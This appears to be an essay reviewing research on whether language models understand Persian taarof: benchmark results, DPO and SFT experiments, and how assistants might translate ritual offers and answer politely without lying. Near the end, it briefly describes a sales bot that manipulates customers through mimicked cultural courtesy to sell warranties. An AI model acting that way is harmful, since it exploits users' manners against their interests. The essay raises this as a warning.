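Replies like these would presumably pass, because they respond in the expected way. But an Iranian colleague who had politely offered rice might be quite offended to hear that her gender was the problem.

The reason a model gives in its reply isn't good evidence of what produced the reply, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues don't say how many replies contained stereotypes. The matched pairs are stronger evidence, because changing the gender changed the results. But in their example of adding a gender to a neutral role, the model's own character becomes a "Female CEO" and the user's role stays the same. It isn't clear how such pairs fit into a comparison of male and female users.

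The models may partly be reflecting real life, since Iranians may use more taarof with women. But the reasons the models gave aren't particularly Iranian. Some non-Iranians in the human study gave the same ones. One wrote about a restaurant bill, "As a gentleman, I will not allow a woman to pay for me." A model that has learned old-fashioned Western gallantry would insist on paying for a woman but let a man pay, which is the pattern in the table.

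### Does training for helpfulness make models too direct?

Gohari Sadr and colleagues see a bias towards Western directness in the models' results. One possible source is the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Commonly, people compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the assistant so that the reward model gives its replies higher scores. If most of these people prefer "Yes, please" to three lines of polite refusal, the assistant will learn to accept offers directly.

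Parts of this account have some support. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on human feedback in Malaysia, cites a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues as finding that models' answers can lean towards English-speaking cultures even in other languages, and that preference training can strengthen this tendency. It adds that recruiting a more varied group of people isn't enough if developers then merge their disagreements into a single score. With taarof, an average of what younger and older Iranians prefer could suit neither group.

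The data can also be narrow. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries, but the conversations are in English. The paper warns that its results may not hold for what people prefer in their own language. This limitation seems especially serious for taarof, since an Iranian who is happy with a direct answer in English might find the same answer abrupt in Persian.

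*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models scored replies inconsistently across languages. Two built on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 favoured English, and one built on the Chinese model Qwen3 favoured Chinese. The paper suggests that this bias comes from the underlying models' pretraining text. If so, preference training may pass on a bias that was already there. *CRISP* (2026) also describes existing reward models as weak on cultural preferences, and proposes one designed for situations where the norm is unstated.

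Fairly good evidence contradicts the broader idea that such training makes models literal-minded. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) compared models at different stages of training. They could already work out some implied meanings after the initial stage, when they had only learned to predict text. Further training on good replies made them markedly better at inferring what a speaker intended, and training on preferences helped too. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models trained to follow instructions did better on similar tasks than versions without that training.

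Both findings could be true. Training might make a model better at recognizing "it's cold in here" as a request to shut the window, and also more likely to answer an Iranian host as an English-speaking guest would. Being good at interpreting hints in general doesn't require familiarity with the customs of taarof, such as how many times to refuse a piece of cake.

But preference training isn't needed to explain the models' answers. People with no Iranian background missed taarof about as often as the models did, and no reward model had adjusted their replies. Learning ordinary English-speaking manners from a great deal of English text would be enough to produce most of the mistakes. To find out whether preference training adds to them, researchers could run TaarofBench on the same model before and after that training. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested only finished chat models, so the effect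 of preference training on how models handle taarof is still conjecture.

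## Can a model be taught taarof?

Training a model on taarof seems to work. Before Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, it gave the expected reply in only 37.2 per cent of the taarof-expected scenarios they had set aside for testing. Afterwards, it did so in 79.5 per cent. But a model that had only learned to refuse would also do much better on those scenarios, so it is harder to tell what this one learned.

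### Three ways to teach it

They compared few-shot prompting, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), all of which start from examples. Take the boss who gets up to pour himself some coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" A good reply would be "No, thank you, please don't trouble yourself." A bad one would be "Yes, please, with milk." (Both replies are invented.)

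Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in the prompt. The model gets the coffee scenario with a good reply, some other scenarios with good replies, and then a new scenario to answer. Its parameters don't change, so the examples don't affect later conversations.

SFT changes the parameters. A training program gives the model the scenario, checks how likely the model is to produce the good reply, and calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

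loss = −log(probability of the good reply)

If the model gives "No" a 10 per cent chance of being the first word, the loss for that word is 2.3. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to make "No" more likely, and by the time its chance reaches 40 per cent, the loss has fallen to 0.9. The program does the same for the rest of the reply and for every other example. It does not use the reply "Yes, please, with milk" in this process.

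DPO uses both replies. It also keeps an unchanged copy of the original model for comparison:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(g / g₀) − log(b / b₀)])

Here g and b are the probabilities that the model now gives to the good and bad replies, and g₀ and b₀ are the copy's probabilities for them. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and σ gives 0.5. If the good reply becomes four times as likely and the bad one a quarter as likely, the bracket rises to 2.8. With β at 0.1, σ gives 0.57, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56. The loss falls whether "No, thank you" becomes more likely or "Yes, please" becomes less likely.

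### The experiment on Llama 3

Gohari Sadr and colleagues used 345 scenarios for training and 105 for testing. They kept each original scenario in the same set as its two variants, so the model couldn't train on the restaurant bill scenario and then be tested on its popcorn variant.

The researchers collected replies to the training scenarios from the five models they had tested and labelled each reply as appropriate or inappropriate. They added good and bad replies written by GPT-4, which they filtered by hand. This produced 532 labelled examples for SFT and DPO. The few-shot prompt had 12 examples, one for each topic.

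The table gives the percentage of test scenarios in which Llama 3 met the expectation. The scenario counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages, which fit totals of 78 taarof-expected and 27 non-taarof scenarios.

| Llama 3 8B | Taarof-expected | Non-taarof |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2 (29 of 78) | 63.0 (17 of 27) |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6 (45 of 78) | – |
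| After SFT | 59.0 (46 of 78) | 77.8 (21 of 27) |
| After DPO | 79.5 (62 of 78) | 70.4 (19 of 27) |

Only DPO clearly outperformed the few-shot prompt. SFT beat it by a single scenario, so a prompt with twelve examples, which takes little work to write, did about as well as SFT with a far larger set of examples.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues take the few-shot result as a sign that Llama 3 already had some knowledge of taarof, which the examples brought out. This is plausible, since its score also rose by about 13 points when the prompts were in Persian. But examples can also help by showing a model how a task works. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 7B 12 examples before asking it multiple-choice questions about life in 13 Arab countries. Its score rose from 52 per cent to an average of 69 with examples from Arab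 countries, and it also reached 69 with examples from the United States. American examples can't have taught it Arab customs, so much of the gain probably came from seeing how the task worked.

TaarofBench has no answer options, so a model has less of a format to learn. However, if most of the 12 examples showed somebody declining something, the model could have just learned to decline. Scores on the non-taarof scenarios would have shown whether it did, but Gohari Sadr and colleagues published none for the few-shot prompt.

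### What 105 scenarios can show

DPO raised the model's score by 42 points to 79.5 per cent. That gain is far too large to be luck, but the test can't show that the model reached the level of native speakers, who scored 81.8 per cent. If the 78 test scenarios were unrelated, the model's score would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. But they come from only 26 originals, and if the variants add little new information, the margin is closer to 15 points. The native speakers also answered a different selection of 30 scenarios.

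The training scores are another reason for caution. After DPO, the model met the expectation in 68.4 per cent of the taarof-expected scenarios it had trained on, 11 points lower than on the test scenarios. A model normally does at least as well on its training material as on new material. The untrained model had scored slightly lower on the test scenarios than on the training ones, so the test wasn't easier. Most likely, chance raised the test score a little, and the model's true success rate on new scenarios of this kind may be closer to 70 per cent.

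SFT shows the opposite pattern, with 93.5 per cent on the training scenarios and 59.0 on the test. This is typical of overfitting, in which a model learns its examples too closely and gains much less on new ones. The SFT run went through its examples ten times, giving the model plenty of chances to memorise particular replies, while the DPO run went through its examples three times. Fewer passes might have narrowed SFT's gap. The two runs also used different software and settings, so the experiment can't show that DPO is generally better for teaching taarof.

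The non-taarof results are too few to rank the methods. DPO got two more scenarios right than the untrained model and SFT got four more, out of 27 scenarios made up of nine originals and their variants. The untrained model scored 63.0 per cent on these scenarios but 86.6 per cent on the non-taarof scenarios in the training set. Two unusually hard originals and their variants would be enough to explain the difference. On the larger training set, DPO left the non-taarof score almost unchanged, at 85.7 per cent.

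GPT-4 both wrote some of the training replies and judged the test, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning what GPT-4 accepts. Iranians could check this by rating replies from the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which.

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rate about 31,700 answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, then trained models on the best and worst answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Llama 3.1 8B's average score on Arab culture rose from 3.30 to 3.86 out of 10. Llama started weak but gained more than the other three models in all three languages, so a poor first score on taarof doesn't mean that a model can't learn it. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start weak hardly improve, but their results support this for Mistral 7B and not for Llama.

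### The footballer and the grandson

In one scenario, the model plays a footballer who has just scored the winning goal, and an opponent calls the goal fantastic. Before training, Llama 3 answered that it was thrilled to have contributed and that it was always a great feeling to score the winner. After DPO, it said, "It was a team effort, but I'm glad I could contribute to the win," and then credited the other team with fighting hard.

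This is an improvement, though a smaller one than the change from fail to pass suggests. The first reply had also praised the team. The second credits more people, including the man who has just lost, which is close to the Persian ideal of *shekasteh-nafsi*. After SFT, the model thanked the opponent and said "it was just a game". That reply also passed, but the opponent might well find it dismissive.

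The DPO-trained model failed a scenario in which it played a grandson at a family dinner. His grandfather is talking about a family holiday and asks, "What do you think about the holiday destination, my dear?" The model called it a wonderful idea, then added "if I may suggest" and proposed the Caspian Sea or Persepolis. It was expected to hold back at first and let others decide, especially with an elder present.

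The reply has the right tone, but the grandson still gives his opinion first. He could have said that he would be happy wherever his grandfather chose, like the boy who answers "whatever you command" when his family discusses selling the orchard. But this grandfather asked a direct question, and many in his place would probably be pleased with the suggestion.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues attribute such failures to the subtlety of taarof. That explanation fits the grandson example better than some of their others. In one, the model plays a child, and an elderly man on his porch asks whether anyone would like some strawberries. After SFT, the model answered, "yes, i would love some strawberries." The rule it missed is the simple one from the coffee scenario.

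### A norm or a habit of refusing?

A model that always refused would do badly on the non-taarof scenarios, where it should accept the instructor's cake, the employee's traditional tea and the souvenirs at the gala dinner. DPO didn't lower the non-taarof score on the test, so the model can't have been refusing everything. It also learned to do more than refuse. In the role of a cleaner, a trained model played down its work when the host gave it a tip, and one borrowing money for a house asked whether the loan was too much trouble.

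But the model may still have learned something simpler than taarof. In some non-taarof scenarios, the wording reveals the expected response. The cooking instructor asks for feedback on her cake, and the branch manager says "please accept". A model could learn to refuse offers and grant requests, and pass both scenarios, without considering what the instructor or the manager would lose if it refused.

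The printed replies after DPO are mixed evidence on whether the model learned taarof. Three of the six successes begin with some version of "no, no". The model was expected to ask whether the lender was sure, both for the house loan and when borrowing a guitar for a month. It did so for the loan, but for the guitar it said only that it wouldn't ask if it weren't important. It had evidently not learned a rule that it applied every time.

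DPO can easily teach a shortcut, because anything that tends to distinguish good replies from bad ones helps to reduce the loss. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how often someone could pick the better of two replies by looking at a single feature:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of good replies with the feature − share of bad replies with it|

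A model could gain from leaning towards refusal even when the training data include scenarios both with and without taarof. As an invented example, suppose that when taarof is due, 80 per cent of good replies and 20 per cent of bad ones contain a refusal. Looking only for a refusal would then pick the better reply 80 per cent of the time. If the shares were reversed in non-taarof scenarios, which make up about a third of the training set, this shortcut would still be right about 60 per cent of the time overall.

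More examples of the same kind wouldn't solve this. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain that the shortcut comes from a pattern in the data, which remains however much data there is. They recommend adding ties, which are pairs of equally good replies that differ only in some incidental feature, and marking each reply as the better one half the time. For taarof, one reply in a tie might begin "No, no, no" and the other "You're very kind", and both would then decline the coffee. This should discourage the model from relying on the opening words, but it wouldn't teach the model when to accept.

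### An experiment that could tell

A better test would use the same words in both kinds of scenario. In the first, a boss making himself tea asks an employee, "Would you like some?" In the second, an employee who has brought a traditional tea from her own culture asks the chief executive the same question. Iranians would expect the employee in the first scenario to refuse at first and the chief executive in the second to accept. The model would score only if it got both right.

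A model that always refused would get half of the individual scenarios right but none of the pairs. One that refused 80 per cent of the time, regardless of the situation, would get 16 per cent of the pairs right. To score well on the pairs, a model would have to base its answer on who was offering the tea and why.

Researchers could then test the model on the same scene in a Toronto office, where an employee can simply accept the boss's tea. TaarofBench's standard prompts set the scene in Iran and ask for a reply in English, so a model trained on such scenarios might decline tea everywhere, and it might not decline it when replying in Persian. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

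Researchers could also leave some types of taarof out of the training. The training and test scenarios have different scenes but draw on the same 30 types, so a model may only need to apply a rule from training to a new scene. If a model trained only on food, gifts and invitations also let a professor speak first, it would have learned something broader about deference.

Finally, the other person could keep offering. Only a few TaarofBench scenarios, such as the one with the host's chocolate, show a model when to stop refusing. A model that still refused tea after the host had poured it and put it in front of the guest would have learned taarof incorrectly.

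### Training on contrasting cases

A study of other customs suggests that contrasting examples can teach a model more than good replies alone. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) trained three models on scenes from 67 countries and kept another eight countries for testing. In one scene, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host should put aside to open later. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B gave advice that fitted the local custom, for countries in the training set.

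| Training | Prompt names only the country | Prompt also states the true custom | Prompt also states a false custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 |
| SFT on good answers | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| SFT with false customs added | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved the model's answers when the prompt gave only the country. But it also made the model more likely to accept a false claim in the prompt that Indonesians open presents at once. The researchers then added training examples in which the prompt described a false custom and the good answer corrected it. The model learned to resist such claims equally well for the eight countries it had not trained on, so it had learned a general way of treating them, beyond facts about particular countries.

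The training also made the model more sceptical of true customs, and Arif and colleagues found that such training made models less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scene. The same side effect would be awkward in a model trained on taarof, because hosts sometimes really do want a guest to take the last piece of cake.

### Teaching the reason as well

A model trained on an example of an employee declining the boss's coffee might learn a rule about bosses, about first offers or about coffee. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, then trained both identically on the preferences themselves. One copy went on to favour affordable things in general, and the other took more pro-American positions. Documents explaining why an Iranian employee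 declines coffee might similarly help a model apply the custom to new situations, but this has not been tested.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from training Claude models to behave well in ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits. Training on replies that also explained the reasons for good behaviour worked better than training on replies that only showed it. Taarof is a very different subject, but the result is another reason to test a trained model on unfamiliar kinds of scenario.

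Explicit reasoning about customs has had mixed success. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) used direct preference optimisation to train a model to consider a country's norms before answering, but this worked only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the work between two models. The first outputs the custom that applies, and the second, without further training, uses it to write the reply. On open-ended questions from the SafeWorld test, 76.8 per cent of the replies reflected the relevant norm, compared with 58.8 per cent when the researchers instead trained the second model on sample replies.

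Most of that advantage came from simply including the first model, which was more than twice the size of the second and raised the score to 72.7 per cent even without training. Before training a model for taarof, it might therefore be worth testing how much it helps to ask a large model to say what an Iranian would expect before it replies.

*NORMCRAFT* also found that training on sample replies can make a model worse at other tasks. The second model's score on multiple-choice social studies questions fell from 94.0 to 83.5 per cent. Gohari Sadr and colleagues reported results for their trained models only on TaarofBench, so it isn't clear what else the training changed. A model trained to decline a boss's coffee might also decline a user's offer to send a file it needs.

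## How should an AI assistant respond to taarof?

TaarofBench tests only role-play, but an assistant also has to translate courtesies between other people and answer users who are courteous to it. A model that plays a polite Iranian well could still tell a tourist that a pair of glasses is free when the shopkeeper is only refusing payment out of politeness.

### Playing a part and drafting messages

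Someone about to visit Iran might ask an assistant to play a Tehran shopkeeper so she can practise paying. The assistant should refuse her money a few times, because she is practising how to handle those refusals. This isn't lying under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. It allows models to write untrue things where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, such as in role-play.

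Drafting a message takes more care because a real person will act on it. Suppose a man asks for a reply to his aunt's dinner invitation. A polite refusal would be good taarof, but the assistant needs to know whether he wants to go. If he does, his aunt might take the refusal as final. If he doesn't, a refusal that sounds ritual will probably lead her to invite him again. The assistant can ask him, or write two versions and explain how his aunt is likely to take each one.

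The recipient's background matters as well. A tenant in Toronto might ask for an English translation of a Persian message telling her landlord that the heating has failed but he mustn't trouble himself. An Iranian landlord would probably realise that she wants it repaired, but a Canadian one might do nothing. The assistant should point this out and suggest a plain request, even though she asked only for a translation.

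### Translating *qābele nadāre*

A tourist in Isfahan asks the price of some tea glasses, and the shopkeeper answers *qābele nadāre* (or *ghabel nadare*). If her phone translates this literally as "It is not worthy of you", she may think he is advising her not to buy them. Translating it as "It's free" would be worse, because she might take the glasses without paying.

Film subtitlers have the same problem. Yaqubi and Rahman (2021), in *Qābeli nadāre (It is not worthy of you)*, looked at how English subtitles render ritual offers of money in Iranian films. They identified the offers by their wording and cultural setting, described four ways subtitlers had handled them, and surveyed non-Iranian viewers. The table applies the four approaches to the tea glasses, using invented subtitles and viewer reactions.

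| What the subtitler does with the offer | Possible subtitle | What a viewer might think |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | (Only the price appears) | This is an ordinary sale |
| Makes it a genuine offer | "You can have them for free." | The glasses are a gift |
| Replaces it with something other than an offer | "They aren't good enough for you." | He has a low opinion of his own glasses |
| Keeps it as a ritual offer | "For you? Nothing! Be my guest." | He is being polite, or perhaps generous |

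Subtitlers have little space and time. Yaqubi and Rahman conclude that subtitlers can rely on the scenes before and after the offer, the rest of the dialogue, and viewers' knowledge of Persian culture or of similar customs elsewhere. If the customer gets out his wallet in the next shot, viewers can work out that the glasses weren't free. But the tourist in the shop has to decide whether to pay without seeing what happens next.

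An assistant can help her more than a subtitle could. It might write, "He's being polite, but he expects you to pay. Ask him again for the price." It can add the literal meaning underneath if she is curious. In an earpiece, where time is as short as in a film, "He's being polite, ask again" would be enough.

OpenAI tells models not to change anything in a translation that the user didn't ask them to change. In a chat, the model may point out a problem. If a developer's program requests only the translation, the model should return it without comment. These rules don't determine which English sentence is faithful to *qābele nadāre*. A linguist probably wants the literal words, while the tourist wants to know whether to pay. OpenAI also tells models to consider the intent behind a request as well as its wording, which favours explaining the courtesy to the tourist.

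An assistant can also read too much taarof into a phrase. Iranians also say *qābele nadāre* when they hand over a birthday present, and then the gift is real. A model that had learned to translate the phrase as "please pay" would wrongly tell the recipient to pay for her present. If the assistant has only the phrase and no setting, it should explain that the listener is expected to pay in a shop but can say thank you for a present.

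Refusals need even more caution. An assistant might be interpreting between a nurse and an Iranian patient who says he doesn't want to trouble anyone for a painkiller. It can translate what he said and tell the nurse that he may be refusing out of politeness, but it shouldn't turn his refusal into a request. The nurse can then ask him again and let him decide.

The same applies when an assistant acts for someone. If it is buying a second-hand sofa and the seller writes *qābele nadāre*, it shouldn't assume the sofa is free and arrange to collect it. It should politely ask for the price again, then check it with the user unless she has already set a budget.

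### "I won't trouble you any more"

Suppose Maryam is applying for a job in Canada and asks an assistant, in Persian, to correct her English covering letter. It makes a dozen corrections and offers to check her CV as well. She replies, "May your hand not hurt, you're a real master. I won't trouble you any more." She would actually like the assistant to check her CV.

The simplest reply is "You're welcome. Good luck!", which takes Maryam at her word. There is a good case for this. People need to be able to refuse a machine without an argument. The assistant has no face to protect and Maryam doesn't owe it anything, so the usual reasons for a ritual refusal are mostly missing. Many Iranians also find taarof a burden, and some might be glad of a conversation where they didn't have to use it.

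But Maryam keeps up her manners whoever is listening, so she may well say "I won't trouble you" out of habit. If the assistant simply wishes her luck, she may send off a CV full of mistakes.

A reply in full taarof would insist, "I won't let you go until you've sent me that CV!" This could be charming from a friend but irritating from a program, and a user who really had finished would have to refuse again.

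The assistant can instead repeat the offer once and make it easy to accept: "It's no trouble at all. If you'd like me to look at the CV, just paste it here. Good luck with the application!"

A rough calculation shows why one repetition is reasonable even when the refusal is probably real. Let p be the chance that the refusal is ritual, L the loss if somebody who wanted help goes without it, and c the annoyance of reading an unwanted offer. Repeating the offer is worthwhile if

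p × L > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (c + L)

If going without help would be nine times as bad for a user as reading one extra sentence, the assistant should repeat its offer whenever there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she refused only out of politeness. These numbers are invented, and going without would matter much less if she had declined a joke.

An assistant needs to be surer before it acts against a refusal. Suppose it could rewrite the CV in Maryam's files without her. If doing this against her real wishes would be nine times as bad as leaving her without help, the assistant would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that she wanted the help. It can hardly ever be that sure from a few polite words, since even the usual signs of a ritual refusal don't reliably separate it from a real one. OpenAI similarly says that its models should weigh the harm of a wrong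 guess against the inconvenience of a question, and ask for confirmation before doing anything that goes beyond what the request clearly implies. An assistant should take a refusal literally when the action would spend money, send a message, delete something or share personal information.

If Maryam declines a second time, the assistant should stop offering. An Iranian host may have to keep pressing because the food will be taken away. In a chat, Maryam can paste her CV an hour later without needing another offer.

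Surveys about taarof between people can't show which of these replies Persian-speaking users prefer. Someone who dislikes fighting over a restaurant bill might still find a blunt assistant cold, and someone who enjoys taarof with her aunt might find it absurd from an assistant. A useful study would give the same users both kinds of reply and ask them afterwards which refusals they had meant. It would need to include heritage speakers as well as people living in Iran, and people of different ages, because younger Iranians have a lower opinion of taarof.

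### Modesty and white lies

Maryam also called the assistant a master. A thoroughly modest reply would be, "Not at all, my corrections were worthless. Your own letter was much better." When people say such things to each other, the usual defence is that nobody believes them. But if Maryam believed the assistant, she might send her original letter, with its dozen mistakes.

OpenAI forbids its models to tell white lies. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the model must not assure him that she will. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends them to have. Under this document, Claude "should basically never directly lie or actively deceive" the people it deals with.

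Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats every untrue sentence as a lie. OpenAI says a model isn't lying when it makes up statistics for a satirical article at a user's request, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Anthropic calls a related case "performative assertions". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, explains the term as playing devil's advocate or another character. He counts such assertions among the exceptions to his own strict code of honesty, along with bluffing in the board game Diplomacy and occasions when everybody knows the words have lost their meaning.

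That last exception describes taarof between two Iranians fairly well, but it fits Maryam's case less well because she can't be sure the assistant is doing taarof. Assistants do make mistakes, and their developers want them to admit it. When one tells her its corrections may be worthless, she could reasonably take this as a warning. With a modest colleague, she would know from experience how much of the modesty to discount.

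The assistant could avoid the problem by answering with a set phrase that makes no claim about the letter, such as *lotf dārid*, "you have kindness". It could also share the credit by telling her, if true, that the letter was already well organised and mostly needed its articles corrected. Both replies are modest in a recognisably Persian way, and she can safely act on them.

A phrase like *qābel nistim*, "we are not worthy", is a harder case. OpenAI lets models answer pleasantries such as "how are you?" naturally, as long as this is unlikely to make the user think the model is human. In another of its examples, a user calls the model their favourite AI, and the approved reply thanks the user and adds, "it means a lot". That seems no more literally true of a program than "we are not worthy". If OpenAI accepts the English formula, it should accept the Persian one too, because otherwise its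 honesty rule would partly be a preference for English-speaking manners.

The approved reply would probably have failed on TaarofBench, as Llama 3's very similar answer about its handwriting did. A developer who trained a model to score well on both would have to decide which reply was better.

So an assistant can sensibly use formulas that nobody would act on, such as "I'm at your service". If somebody might act on a claim, the assistant should make it only when it is true, as with "my answer isn't very good", "this costs nothing" or "your draft is perfect". A shop's chatbot could greet a customer as an honoured guest, but if it said *qābele nadāre* at the checkout, it should show the price beside it.

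Users' own modesty is harder to deal with. Suppose a man sends the assistant a short story and calls it a worthless scribble. A friend who knew taarof would protest that it was wonderful. OpenAI tells its models to be a firm sounding board and not to dole out praise, so the assistant can't protest unless it has found something to admire. It can thank him for sharing the story and begin by discussing the best paragraph. If he asked for criticism, it should then give him that too, since he may have called the story worthless out of modesty and still want to improve it.

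Writing in Persian doesn't loosen these rules. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI says that adapting a model to a place or a person must not override any rule above the lowest level, "guideline". Context alone can change a guideline. A user who asks for a realistic pirate gets some swearing without requesting it, and a user who writes formal Persian could likewise get warmer and more formal replies. The rule against lying is one level higher, and only explicit instructions can override it. If Maryam asked the assistant to practise taarof with her, it could therefore tell her that its work was nothing.

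This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document that December and again in August 2026. Its summaries in *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention teenagers, false premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but not white lies, so the ban very likely still stands. The new section's title suggests that OpenAI wouldn't want a model to understate its abilities out of politeness.

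### Guessing who wants taarof

All this assumes the assistant knows taarof is relevant. Maryam wrote in Persian and used a Persian formula, which is decent evidence. A surname is much weaker evidence. Someone named Hosseini who writes in English from Toronto may have grown up with taarof, may have learned only a little from their grandparents, or may not be Iranian at all. Even writing in Persian isn't proof, since people in Afghanistan and Tajikistan speak it too.

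Gohari Sadr and colleagues warn that developers who adapt models to culture could collect or infer sensitive information about users, and call for clear rules on handling it. An Iranian emigrant might have good reasons not to want a company to keep a record of where she comes from. They also worry that a model could treat people differently because of their perceived background. An assistant would be doing this if it took Ms Hosseini's "no" less seriously than Ms Smith's, and Ms Hosseini might never find out.

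Two of OpenAI's examples suggest a more careful approach. When a user who has said they live in the United States asks whether Black lives matter, the model answers yes and mentions that the phrase is also a political slogan. When somebody asks in Korean whether all lives matter, it just answers yes, without the American background. In both cases the model relies on what the user has said and the language they chose, so it doesn't have to guess their ethnicity.

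An assistant often doesn't need to guess who it is talking to, because a reply like "It's no trouble, just paste it here if you'd like" is polite in both Toronto and Tehran. If the assistant gives everyone that reply, Maryam gets her second chance to accept and Ms Smith loses a couple of seconds. The assistant needs to know who the user is only for heavier taarof, such as self-lowering phrases or repeated insistence.

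An assistant can reinforce stereotypes even when it guesses correctly that someone is using taarof. Gohari Sadr and colleagues acknowledge that their test may oversimplify taarof, and that misrepresenting a custom could reinforce harmful stereotypes or lead to inappropriate behaviour when the stakes are high. If an assistant told a Canadian manager that taarof means "Iranians don't mean what they say", the manager might ignore an Iranian employee who turned down overtime and meant it. A better explanation would describe the usual situations, say that people differ, and suggest that the manager ask the employee privately.

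Developers could also use taarof against people. Gohari Sadr and colleagues warn of deceptive systems that manipulate people by mimicking their culture. A sales bot might address a customer as "your excellency", praise his generosity, refuse to discuss money and then try to sell him an extended warranty, which he would by then feel mean refusing. People do this to each other too, but a bot could do it to thousands of customers at once.

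Gohari Sadr and colleagues recommend giving users transparent options to control how a system adapts to them, so that it doesn't make assumptions about their background. A formality setting would be a start, though a very courteous user might be reluctant to ask for more courtesy. A user who wants less can write the Persian phrase *bedun-e taarof*, "without taarof", and the assistant should answer plainly from then on. Between people, the phrase is sometimes taarof itself, but an assistant can take it literally with little risk because the user can change her mind in the next message.
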